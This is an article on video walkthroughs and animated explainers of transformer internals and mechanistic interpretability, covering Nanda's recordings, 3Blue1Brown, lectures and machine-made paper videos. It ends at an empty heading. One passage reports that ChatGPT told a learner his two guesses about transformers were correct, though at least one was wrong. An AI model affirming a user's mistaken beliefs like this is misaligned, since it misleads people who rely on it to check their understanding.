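# Video paper walkthroughs and visual explainers of transformer internals

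## What a transformer computes, and the kinds of video made about it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and other current language models. Engineers design its structure, but training sets the billions of numbers that govern its behaviour, so nobody can tell from the structure alone what a trained model does with a sentence. Since 2021, researchers who study this problem have put some of their work on YouTube, filming themselves reading papers aloud or running experiments with the mistakes left in. These recordings may preserve doubts and false starts that a published paper leaves out. Animated videos about transformers have reached a much larger audience, but a tidy animation of a mechanism may make viewers too confident about what happens inside a real model.

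### One sentence through the network

*Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) starts with the unfinished sentence "To date, the cleverest thinker of all time was". The model's task is to predict what comes next. The text is the written version of a film by Grant Sanderson, whose YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown animates mathematics.

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the words here stay whole, but "cleverest" is split into "cle", "ve" and "rest", and the comma gets its own token, for a total of twelve. (Sanderson afterwards pretends that every token is a word, to make the examples easier to follow.) Each token is then matched in a look-up table to its embedding, the list of numbers, or vector, that represents it when it enters the model. In GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose dimensions Sanderson uses throughout, the table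 has 50,257 entries, each 12,288 numbers long. At this stage the vector for "was" contains only which token it is and where it is in the text, and nothing about thinkers or cleverness.

The model then processes twelve vectors in parallel, one per token. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so the vector for "was" gradually accumulates information that has little to do with the word itself.

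A transformer alternates between two types of block. An attention block consists of attention heads, 96 of them in each block of GPT-3. Each head copies information only from earlier token positions to later ones, with weights that it computes from the text, so the vector for "thinker" can take in "cleverest", but not the reverse. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains that this restriction is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once, and later tokens would give the answers away. In its example of a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was", the last vector starts as the embedding of "was" and has to end up holding whatever in the book is relevant to the name.

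Textbooks usually describe an attention block as concatenating the outputs of its heads and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a founding paper of the research that the walkthroughs discuss, instead describes each head as working independently and adding its own result to the residual stream. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, as ht0324 explains in *Transformer Circuits*, a blog review of the paper, but the second makes it possible to study one head at a time. Sanderson's popular film also shows each head producing a change and the model adding all the changes up.

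Next, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The values just after the nonlinear function are the neurons, and GPT-3 has close to 50,000 of them per block. MLP blocks get less coverage than attention, but they contain most of the model's parameters. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, count about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in the MLP blocks and just under 58 billion in the attention heads.

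GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block, so the vector at each position receives 192 additions. The prediction uses only the last vector, the one at "was". One more matrix turns it into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce a longer text, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the computation again.

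### Features and circuits

All of this describes the format of the computation, not what any particular one of GPT-3's 9,216 attention heads does. Sanderson and Sun say openly that the head behaviours in their examples are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. Neel Nanda has recorded many of the videos about the field. He worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who led the transformer circuits research there, then worked independently, and was about to join DeepMind when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Later that year, in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said the field starts from the bold hypothesis that trained networks contain algorithms that make sense to humans. He also warned that researchers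 can very easily trick themselves.

Two terms recur in this work. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether a word is plural, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the model's vector space. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation.

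Nanda's example of a circuit uses his own name. Suppose a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" several times and now reaches "Neel" again. An earlier step has moved information forward by one position, so the vector at each old "Nanda" records that "Neel" came before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses that record at the new "Neel" to attend to the old "Nanda" positions and raise the probability of "Nanda" as the next token. The circuit also works on random tokens if the sequence repeats, so the model cannot simply be recalling familiar phrases. Nanda and his colleagues first found induction heads in a model with only two layers and no MLP blocks. In a follow-up paper, they studied models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later reported seeing induction heads in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

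### Three kinds of video

In a paper walkthrough, a researcher shows a paper on screen and comments on it aloud. The speaker is often one of the paper's authors. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda talks for three hours about which parts of Anthropic's paper he finds underrated, which he thinks are a waste of time and which he expects to replicate. Other walkthroughs run for about an hour per part. Walkthroughs are meant for viewers with some background knowledge. Nanda hoped that *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which he recorded with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning, would be accessible to people who had not read the paper, but he expected those who understood transformers to get more out of it. The videos involve hardly any production work. Nanda recorded the *Mathematical Framework* walkthrough in a call booth,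 talking into a laptop microphone until three in the morning.

A recorded research session shows an experiment instead of a finished paper. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trains a small transformer, writes the code as he goes and spends fifteen minutes working out why the training loss keeps spiking. He wanted viewers to see how long things take and what being confused looks like. A page on the mirror site clip.africa, *real-time research walkthrough*, lists this session at 1 hour 38 minutes and a later two-part session at nearly five hours. The recording is still selective, because Nanda picked a small, self-contained question that would record well, and he admitted that he would not have published the result if it had been too much of a mess.

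An animated explainer is a scripted and edited film that shows a mechanism in moving diagrams. 3Blue1Brown's films on language models run from eight minutes to just under half an hour. They are the work of a small company more than of one person, and 3Blue1Brown's *About the Channel* lists people for animation and writing, for operations and for music. Sanderson wrote his own software, manim, to make the diagrams. The films are for anyone curious about the subject, but teachers use them too. Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets* assigns the channel's first neural-network series as lecture videos. According to a description reproduced in Saka's *A video*, Sanderson made the shortest of the language-model films for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum.

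Some well-known videos fall between these kinds. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes lectures as long as Nanda's recordings for an audience nearly as large as Sanderson's. Anthropic's early talks on transformer circuits resemble a seminar. *Transformer Circuit Videos* asks viewers to treat them like early results shared at a research group meeting, with "very rough" thinking and possible errors.

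### From 2017 to 2026

3Blue1Brown's first series on neural networks came out between 5 October and 3 November 2017. It uses a network that recognises handwritten digits as its example and does not cover transformers. In the description of the first video, *But what is a neural network?* (2017), Sanderson recommends Chris Olah's blog to viewers who want to learn more, so the link between the popular series and the later research on circuits predates both sets of transformer videos.

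Anthropic published its mathematical framework on 22 December 2021. According to *Transformer Circuits*, an Alignment Forum post from the time, the YouTube talks came out alongside the paper and covered the findings in more detail. By then, Anthropic's researchers already considered part of the series out of date and referred viewers of the first talks to the paper.

On his website, Nanda dates his first walkthrough to 14 October 2022 and his first recorded research session to 1 November. He made three more walkthroughs before the end of the year, one of them with the researchers who wrote the paper, and in March 2023 he added one in which he replicates a paper's results. He credits the idea to Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had filmed himself reading an interactive paper in the style of a video-game commentary.

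Sanderson returned to neural networks in 2024, releasing the overview of transformers on 1 April, the film on attention on 7 April, the film on MLP blocks on 31 August and the short film for the museum on 20 November. In *3Blue1Brown*, Willison (2024) called the attention film by far the clearest explanation of the topic he had seen. In February 2025, Karpathy released a three-and-a-half-hour lecture on how models like ChatGPT work. That July, 3Blue1Brown published a guest film on models that generate images and video, made by Welch Labs, which also produces animated explainers.

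At the end of the film on MLP blocks, Sanderson says the next chapter will cover training, including the cost function for language models, fine-tuning with human feedback and scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve with size and data). He delivered part of this nearly two years later, in a different form. In the newsletter *Reinventing Entropy*, he says that in April 2026 he planned one video on cross-entropy, which is that cost function, and that within two months it had grown into a three-part series on information theory. He released the first part of "Compression is Intelligence" on 7 June 2026. According to Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*, its link to AI is the mathematical equivalence of prediction and compression, which means that a model that predicts the next token well also compresses text well. The second part, *But what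 is Cross-Entropy?* (Sanderson, 2026), followed on 16 July, and the channel's website places it directly after the chapter on MLP blocks.

There is now a video about the cost function, but the rest of the promised chapter and the third part of the new series seem not to have appeared. In mid-November 2026, the newest lesson on 3Blue1Brown's home page was a talk dated 16 October about the future of mathematics.

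### How many people watch

The best recent counts come from Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a directory that takes its figures from YouTube's data interface and last checked them on or after 9 August 2026. The count for 3Blue1Brown's 2017 film *But what is a neural network?* comes from a May 2026 copy of a language-learning site's page for the film. The two figures for Nanda are less reliable, because one is his recollection in the 2023 interview and the other comes from the mirror site.

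| Video | Published | Length | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown, first neural-network film | October 2017 | 18:40 | 22.5 million | May 2026 |
| 3Blue1Brown, overview of transformers | April 2024 | 27:14 | 11 million | August 2026 |
| 3Blue1Brown, attention | April 2024 | 26:10 | 4.4 million | August 2026 |
| 3Blue1Brown, short film for the museum | November 2024 | 7:58 | 7.1 million | August 2026 |
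| Karpathy, lecture on models like ChatGPT | February 2025 | 3:31:24 | 8.4 million | August 2026 |
| Welch Labs, guest film on image models | July 2025 | 37:20 | 2.0 million | August 2026 |
| Nanda, first paper walkthrough | October 2022 | about 3 hours | about 5,000 | 2023 |
| Nanda, research session on "mover heads", part 1 | 2023 | 1:59:53 | 2,700 | August 2024 |

The overview of transformers has about two thousand times as many views as Nanda's first walkthrough. His count was recorded three years earlier, but even if it had grown tenfold since, the overview would still have more than two hundred times as many. Length alone cannot explain the gap, since many people have started Karpathy's long lecture. How much the viewer must already know probably matters more.

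The two 3Blue1Brown films of April 2024 appeared six days apart, and the one on attention has 40 per cent as many views as the overview. View counts don't show how many different people watched, and nobody outside YouTube knows how many watched to the end. But a large part of the audience has probably seen only the overview, and so missed Sanderson's warning in the attention film that the true behaviour of an attention head is much harder to parse than his example.

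## Paper walkthroughs recorded by researchers

The few thousand people who watch a walkthrough mostly get the speaker's judgement about which sections of the paper matter, which results have held up and where other readers get lost. Papers seldom contain much of this, probably because authors have little to gain from telling reviewers that a section is not worth reading.

### Anthropic's talks of 2021

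Anthropic's first recordings were talks rather than paper readings. According to the Transformer Circuits page that links to them, the researchers made them as an experiment in sharing "very informal thoughts" with colleagues at other institutions. They warned of errors and said they expected the videos to interest mainly people already trying to reverse engineer neural networks.

The talks also let outsiders hear about one result, and dispute it, before there was a paper to read. One of the researchers explained at the time that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* covered roughly the first half of the video series, and that a second paper would cover the rest. The second half was about the "induction bump", a visible bump in the training curve when a model forms induction heads (the heads that continue a repeated phrase).

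A viewer who wrote about the release on the Alignment Forum had watched the whole playlist, found it fascinating and recommended it as a way into the research, but could hardly believe one of the findings. After the bump, large models seemed to be no better than small ones, relatively speaking, at learning from the text in their context. The viewer suspected that other sudden changes might be going unnoticed later in training.

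### Nanda reads alone

Nanda co-wrote the framework paper and thought it the coolest paper he had worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He recorded his three-hour monologue to help readers follow it. He gives much of the same advice in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. He tells newcomers to study the residual stream, the independence of attention heads and the induction circuit closely, and to skim or skip the eigenvalues and tensor products, which have "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper".

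The tensor products are only notation. One reader's notes on Anthropic's paper reduce them to a single line, in which A ⊗ W applied to x just means AxWᵀ. Here x holds the vectors at all positions, A mixes the positions and W transforms each vector. In an interview with Filan, Nanda explained why he was so keen to warn people off the tensor products. People he had mentored understood the rest of the paper, then spent many hours on the tensor products, the eigenvalues and a passage on "virtual weights". These three parts seemed to take them more effort than everything else combined, and Nanda considers them inessential. When Filan said he had liked the tensor products and the eigenvalues, Nanda granted that they are fun for people with a background in mathematics, so his advice on what to skip depends on the reader.

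A spoken commentary can also bring an old paper up to date. In the same notes, the reader asks how the residual stream can carry the output of all the neurons in an MLP block, which has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The reader gives superposition as the answer and credits Nanda with pointing to a later paper on it.

Nanda also says which results he expects to replicate. Anthropic's second paper, *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, reports that induction heads form at about the same time in models of all sizes. In his list, Nanda, who also worked on that paper, calls this "somewhat overblown", because in his preliminary experiments the timing seemed to depend on the learning rate and on how the model encodes position. Readers can't check these unpublished experiments from his remark, but anyone planning to build on the result would want to know about it.

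Viewers responded warmly to the monologue, though some still had trouble following parts of it. A master's student who had tried to read the paper before, with little success, reported understanding its overall results after watching, and found it most useful to be told which mathematics to skip. Another viewer was grateful but struggled most with the section on induction heads and asked for more examples. The speaker was talking to a laptop and could not see when listeners were lost.

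### Readings with company

For his next walkthrough, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda invited three of the paper's authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" when the text has already said that John and Mary went to the shops together. Part 1 is an hour on the main themes, and Part 2 covers the technical details.

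Authors can add a sense of how much they have left unexplained. Nanda's announcement includes follow-up questions from two of them. Variengien asked what the heads do outside this task, and under what conditions other heads compensate when researchers knock some out. Conmy pointed out that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, solves the task by combining MLP blocks, so not all transformers use this circuit. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, one reader suggested that GPT-Neo might be unusual because its developers had trained it without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The discussion then turned to a remark Conmy made about the model in the recording.

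Authors have less reason to criticise their own paper, and this announcement also advertised Redwood's training programme. Writing on his own two years later, Nanda was blunter. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he says he got a lot of value from thinking about the circuit but doubts the paper is worth reading closely, because he thinks it was written to get into ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

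The roles are reversed in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, where Nanda is the author and Charles Frye is the informed outsider. They got only partway through the paper and left the rest for a more technical second part.

An outsider helps most by admitting confusion. Filan's interview with Nanda works the same way, though without the paper on screen, and its full transcript makes the effect easier to see. Filan said that the paper's explanation of how attention heads combine had left him "a little bit mystified". Nanda, who had helped to name the concepts, was sorry to hear this and started again from how a single head works. He also apologised that the algebra was "not good audio content" and said listeners should look at it in the paper, which a video walkthrough can show on screen.

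### One finding, in print and in conversation

The same interview shows how a spoken comment can change the way a printed claim is understood, in this case a claim about how one attention head uses the output of another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. The query at the current position and the keys at earlier positions determine how much the head copies from each of them, and the values determine what it copies. When an earlier head's output feeds into the query, key or value, the authors call this Q-, K- or V-composition, respectively.

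The induction head in the "Neel Nanda" example uses K-composition because the previous head's record of the preceding word goes into the key at the earlier occurrence of "Nanda".

Filan summarised the paper as saying that small two-layer models often, though not always, have a very simple structure in which the only composition is K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. The reader left out this qualification in the notes on Anthropic's paper, writing that "only K composition really happens". Filan told Nanda he was surprised that only one of the three types of composition mattered, and Nanda answered that the statement was "probably just wrong".

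His reason was work that Redwood had done since. Its researchers tested an induction head in a two-layer model under the strict rule of matching on the current token alone. The head did not do especially well, but it did significantly better when it could also use the few tokens before the current one. Nanda's example is a newspaper headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", repeated further down the page. When the model reaches the second "in", a match on that word alone is nearly useless because "in" is so common, while a match on "Red cat found in" is very informative. To look for the longer match, the query at "in" has to contain the preceding words, which earlier heads supply through Q-composition. V-composition still seems unnecessary.

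Nanda cautioned that he had not verified Redwood's results himself and that Redwood had not studied the same models as Anthropic. He thought the strict circuit was correct and important, but only part of the explanation. A commenter on the later version of his reading list was harsher and said that the idealised algorithm isn't much of what these heads do.

Listeners heard a correction, the evidence for it and roughly how sure the speaker was. Someone who relied on the paper, or on notes like the ones above, would have learned the simpler and probably false version. But the correction is in the middle of a long podcast, where few people would think to look for it.

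### One viewer's remaining questions

*Questions I had about transformers* lists about a dozen questions that Patrick Stevens still had after watching two of Nanda's videos, one on transformers in general and the one on the framework paper. He answered some himself and left a few open.

Stevens blames one misunderstanding, about the mathematics of attention, on "bad exposition". He had thought that training fixes how much attention a head pays to each part of the input, and was surprised to hear Nanda describe the attention pattern as an activation, which the model computes afresh for every text. Both ideas are partly true, because training fixes a matrix W, which the model combines with the vectors of the current text to get the pattern.

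He also asks why an MLP block cannot move information between tokens, having heard only that attention heads are the one part of a transformer that can. An MLP block processes each position separately. His last question, which Nanda discusses with Filan, is why the model has separate queries and keys when the two matrices that produce them can be multiplied into one. Only the product matters, so one could double the first matrix and halve the second without changing the result. Keeping them separate is still practical because two narrow matrices contain far fewer numbers than one full-sized matrix would.

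Nanda says in passing in the video that we should expect some paths through the model to matter and most not to, and that this seems to be basically true in practice. Stevens asks why the model's behaviour couldn't come from all the paths about equally. He concludes that there is no inherent reason to expect only some to matter, and that models just tend to learn better this way. Filan, who could question Nanda directly, raised a related worry that the number of paths would become unmanageable. Nanda agreed that the paper's full expansion into paths is a "godawful combinatorial explosion" and said that some of the paper's techniques had not turned out to be very useful or scalable.

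Stevens used ChatGPT in place of a conversation partner and tried out two of his guesses on it. Both times it replied that he was right. He later found out that the first guess was wrong, and people he trusted told him the second was wrong too.

### Whether the effort pays

Nanda claims that the ratio of effort to usefulness is "way better than writing papers". This is plausible as far as his own effort goes, since he recorded the first walkthrough in one take without preparation. Zhu, Lin and Shou (2025) write in *Paper2Video* that an ordinary conference video of two to ten minutes takes several hours of work, most of it on slides, recording and editing. Nanda produced three hours of material with about the same amount of work.

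Part of a walkthrough's usefulness comes from the paper it explains, so it is fairer to compare it with a written commentary. Nanda's annotated list gives his main verdicts on the framework paper in a few hundred words, which take two minutes to read. His three-hour video is worth the extra time only if it explains the mechanisms. His advice on how to use the video has changed somewhat. In the first version of the list, he expected it to be of high value to people who prefer video to reading, and suggested that others look up the sections that confuse them. In the second, he says he has heard that it is best watched after reading the paper.

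Errors in automatic transcripts can make it hard to find a section of a recorded walkthrough. An outside reader recorded a session on Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers, and its machine-made transcript is online as *Anthropic: Circuit Tracing + On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The transcript has "Macinturb" for "mech interp", the usual short name for mechanistic interpretability, so a search for the term would miss the passage. A proper transcript solves this, but someone has to prepare it. FAR.AI published one for Nanda's July 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

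The same session includes a mistake that a referee or co-author would probably have caught. The speaker recalls that Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders (small networks that researchers train to pick out a model's features) used a toy model with, "I think", three layers. This seems to be *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Nanda considers its main weakness to be that it looked only at one-layer models. Most of a live audience has no way of noticing the mistake.

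Nanda's videos give the views of one co-author, who had left Anthropic by the time he made them. Anthropic lists 25 authors for the framework paper, and Nanda told Filan that Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson had done far more of the work than he had. His part in the induction-heads paper, he said, was smaller still. He says clearly that the opinions are his own and that the other authors may not agree with any of them, but no co-author is there to object. In the second version of the written list, Nanda added a warning that the framework paper somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny transformers, and linked to critics, but the 2022 recording is unchanged.

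This evidence supports a narrower claim than Nanda's. A researcher who already knows a paper well can help people who are struggling with it by recording a walkthrough, with only an evening's work, but a recording is a poor place for a correction that the whole field needs.

### Lectures and classes of 2025 and 2026

More recent recordings often come from university courses, where students can interrupt. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, gave three guest lectures in Surya Ganguli's Stanford course in autumn 2025 and then published them. *Stanford Guest Lectures* says Goodfire did so because the field moves fast and some of the company's main research directions had been described publicly only in the "related work" sections of various papers.

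Jack Merullo's lecture shows how quickly the material in Nanda's walkthroughs has become standard. He covers induction heads, "a classic motif", in under three minutes, then spends 36 minutes on the circuit that Wang, Conmy and Variengien presented as new in 2022, focusing on the parts that recur across models and tasks. Ekdeep Singh Lubana begins by asking what should count as an explanation of a language model. Researchers writing a paper usually have to choose one answer and move on to their results. Lubana argues that different answers lead to different kinds of research.

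In the remaining lecture, Atticus Geiger spends 14 minutes on Distributed Alignment Search, a method he helped develop. It uses training to find a part of a model's internal activity that changes the answer in the expected way when researchers swap it between two inputs. Nanda had heard that some people found the paper on this method impenetrable but an earlier YouTube walkthrough of it easy to follow. Goodfire also timestamps the chapters of each lecture, which makes topics much easier to find than in a three-hour monologue.

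David Bau's classes are less polished. Bau Lab (2026) has put timestamped transcripts of them online. In a session from February, Bau explains that a model would represent truth "linearly" if one could take a weighted sum of its neurons and read a large number as true and a small one as false. A few minutes into a session from March, a student points out that remote viewers can see the screen only through a camera, and Bau thanks her for interrupting and shares it properly. Nanda, who recorded alone, learned only from the comments that a viewer wanted clearer diagrams.

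InDeep, a group of researchers from Dutch universities, divides the subject among six presenters, one per video. The series (undated) ends with two videos on circuits and how to find them. Before that, it covers disappointing methods at length, including general-purpose tools that may give unreliable findings and measures that are less suitable for transformers than they first seem. These warnings help beginners, who would otherwise have to piece them together from many papers.

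### Presentations made by machine

Software can now produce a narrated video from a paper with no researcher involved. PaperTalker, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, first uses a language model to write slides from the paper's source files. A second model writes the narration from images of the slides. Other programs then move a cursor to the relevant part of each slide, imitate the author's voice from a short sample and animate a portrait of the author to speak the words. Everything in the narration comes from the paper or the model's general knowledge, and no one asks the author what went wrong during the research.

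To test the system, the researchers collected 101 conference papers with videos their authors had made. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each paper, and a second model answered the questions using the videos. It got 84.2 per cent of the questions on details right with the machine-made videos and 73.8 per cent with the authors' own. On questions of general understanding, the scores were 95.1 and 90.8 per cent. The machine-made videos were also shorter, averaging just under four minutes, compared with six and a quarter.

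On other measures in the same study, however, the authors' own videos did better. A video model comparing two presentations for clarity, delivery and engagement preferred the machine-made one to the author's only 17 per cent of the time. Ten human participants also ranked the authors' videos first, with PaperTalker second. Zhu and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but ten people are too few to show that, and nobody tested what human viewers had learned.

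The quiz shows that a machine can fit more of a paper's content into four minutes than authors tend to fit into six. But it cannot measure what a walkthrough adds, because every correct answer comes from the paper. If the quiz had included Anthropic's framework paper, K-composition would probably have been the correct answer to a question about two-layer models, and a viewer who had listened to Nanda might have got it wrong.

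## Research recorded as it happens

In November 2022, Nanda filmed his first research session. Viewers could watch him look for the answer to a question, whereas a paper walkthrough starts from published results.

### A small transformer with no word order

Attention alone does not account for word order. As Nanda explained to The Inside View, it compares the query at token 17 separately with the keys of tokens 16, 15 and so on, and nothing in those keys shows that tokens 15 and 16 are neighbours. Engineers therefore usually supply the order, for example by adding a different vector to the embedding at each position.

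Nanda wanted to know whether a small transformer could work out the positions without these vectors. He chose a task that depends almost entirely on order, in which the model has to output the previous token at every position. One layer isn't enough, because its heads set their weights by which tokens are present, so shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the output at the current position. With two layers, the first can work out where each token is, and the second can use that to find the previous one. Nanda used EasyTransformer, a software library he was developing and wanted to try out, and put the code online so viewers could follow along.

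Early in training, the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, kept jumping up. These spikes took up about 15 of the session's 98 minutes.

A viewer with the username MadHatter suggested a cause in the comments under Nanda's announcement. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Researchers often raise it from a low value over the first steps, which they call warm-up. For a warm-up of 100 steps, the code should multiply the learning rate by min(step/100, 1), the smaller of the two numbers, so that the multiplier climbs from 0 to 1 and stays there. Nanda had used max, which picks the larger number. His multiplier was 1 instead of 0.5 at step 50, and it kept growing after step 100, reaching 10 instead of 1 at step 1,000.

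The mistake would explain why training was stable at first and then became unstable. MadHatter changed the one word in Nanda's notebook, ran it again and posted a much smoother loss curve. This is only one rerun, but it is fairly convincing because MadHatter had named the cause before testing it. Nanda's published notebook still contained the mistake, so he apparently trained his model without finding it.

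Nanda found that a two-layer model can work out positions without being given them. The recording stops before he has fully explained how, and he asked viewers whether a second half was worth filming. MadHatter, who wanted to find out "how the story ends", noticed that the first MLP block seemed to be producing fairly clean position vectors by the end. Heads in the second layer were also attending to the current token, which the task doesn't obviously require. MadHatter guessed that the model might be erasing information about that token to make room for the answer.

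### How position can be recovered

Researchers call the rule that heads can't look at later tokens the causal mask. Because of it, the number of tokens available to a head depends on its position: one at the first position, two at the second, and i at position i. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, so that each of the i tokens gets a weight of 1/i. Suppose also that every text begins with a special start token, and that the start token's value vector has a 1 in some direction where all the other tokens have a 0. In that direction, the head's output is

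(1/i) × (1 + 0 + 0 + … + 0) = 1/i.

The output is 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the tenth, so it encodes the position. The MLP block can turn this number into a more convenient vector, and a head in the next layer can then match position i with position i − 1. The signal gets harder to read further into the text, because the outputs at positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, while those at positions 100 and 101 differ by only about 0.0001.

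Attention is not enough by itself, because the first token also has to be distinguishable from the others. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) includes a proof of this for an input of identical tokens. At position i, every head gives each available token a weight of 1/i, but the average of any number of identical vectors is that same vector, so the model's output is the same at every position.

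*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with a start token and suitable weights, the first layer alone can compute every token's position and write it into the residual stream. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) criticises the proof for relying on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate almost any function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is large enough, or that training will find the right weights.

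A model could also recover positions without a special first token. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, start from the fact that neighbouring positions average over almost the same tokens. In the simplest case, attention is spread evenly and the tokens' vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The averages at positions k and m (with k the earlier) then have a cosine similarity of √(k/m), where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is about 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.5 for positions 10 and 40. A model could in principle use these similarities to work out which tokens are close together.

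Zuo and colleagues looked for this pattern in small models on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two tokens had the more similar vector, which would be about half the time by chance. Between the embeddings and the output of the first layer, the share rose from 49 to 97 per cent in an untrained six-layer model and from 58 to 91 per cent in a trained model. So the information is there before training, although this doesn't prove that a trained model uses it. An earlier theory held that models get position from the length of the vectors, which tends to shrink as the average takes in more tokens, but Zuo and colleagues found that the lengths were often out of order in the trained models.

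It is unclear which of these methods Nanda's model used. The clean vectors after the first MLP block would fit the start-token explanation, but a model could also compute them from similarities.

### The same question in a published paper

Haviv, Ram and colleagues had reported the effect in much larger models eight months before Nanda's session, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without explicit positions, and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The models without positions were always slightly worse. The largest model had a perplexity of 13.10 without position information, 13.05 with learned position vectors, and 12.51 with the best method they tried, which makes heads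 favour nearby tokens.

Haviv and colleagues then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from the model's internal vectors. After the first layer the probe did no better than chance, but within four layers its predictions were roughly right. By the middle of the network it was about as accurate as on a model with learned position vectors. One layer can encode position in theory, but this model took several, perhaps because it was also learning a whole language. The probe was also less accurate later in the text, as expected from a signal like 1/i.

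They also checked whether the model uses word order. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

One of Nanda's viewers guessed that the trick "wouldn't work without causal attention masking", and Nanda agreed, since everything would then be symmetric. Haviv and colleagues had already tested this by training models without a causal mask to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. These models reached perplexities of about 4 with position information and 147 without it.

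Nanda didn't know about the paper when he made the recording. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers who had traced the GPT-2 circuit, linked to it in the comments, and Nanda replied that someone had also pointed it out to him on Twitter. A referee would probably have asked for a comparison with the paper before publication. The recording shows how the experiment came about, but it covers only one toy model on one task. The paper covers several model sizes and two collections of text, and tests what happens without the mask, so viewers need it to find out how general the result is.

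### What a paper would have left out

The complaint that papers hide how scientists think is much older than YouTube. Medawar (1964), who had won the Nobel Prize in Medicine, made it in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date the talk to 1963, and the BBC lists the programme on 4 January 1964 as a second broadcast.) Medawar argued that a paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, but he did not accuse scientists of getting their facts wrong.

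Medawar objected above all to the order in which papers present things. In the results section, authors list facts as if they had gathered them with no expectations, and only in the discussion do they pretend to ask what the facts mean. He thought this reverses the real process, in which a scientist starts with a guess about how things will turn out, and that guess determines which experiments are worth doing and which observations are relevant. He wanted scientists to put the discussion first and to admit that their hypotheses come from imagination.

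Garrett Baker watched Nanda's session and came to a similar conclusion about his own work. He wrote that it had shown him some possible mistakes in how he designed experiments, mainly that he had never had a theory of what the network was doing. He had multiplied matrices and plotted the results, and occasionally got an interesting picture, but he didn't know what to do with it because he had no expectations to revise.

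Nanda agreed with him only in part. He thought that forming and testing hypotheses works pretty well, but he warned against becoming overconfident in a wrong one. He also described a valid but harder approach, in which the researcher starts without any real hypothesis, applies a set of standard tools, and forms one from the results. He had himself been surprised to find that a network that does modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2) uses trigonometric identities.

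In his 2023 conversation with The Inside View, Nanda went further and said that plotting things and following his curiosity "in a fairly undirected fuzzy way" had been his most productive way of working. This counts against Medawar's claim that all experimental work, even exploratory work, starts from some expectation about the outcome. But Nanda also says in the interview that it is best to have perhaps two hypotheses and assume both are probably wrong, because people who have no idea what is going on struggle to notice surprises.

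Nanda says that exploring gives him "surface area". When Baker asked what this meant, he described a mental list of confusing phenomena, somewhat useful ideas and things he could investigate next. Little of this would appear in a paper, because by the time researchers write one, they have dropped most of the list and know which ideas worked. In a recording, the researcher has to say what he is thinking before he knows whether it is right.

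Papers have even less room for the loss spikes. If Nanda had written up the experiment, he might have given the learning rate in an appendix, and nobody would have known about the 15 minutes he lost. Beginners whose own training runs keep failing benefit from seeing that an experienced researcher can lose a sixth of a session to a problem caused by one wrong word. They also see what he checks first and when he decides to carry on anyway.

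### Whether watching teaches the skill

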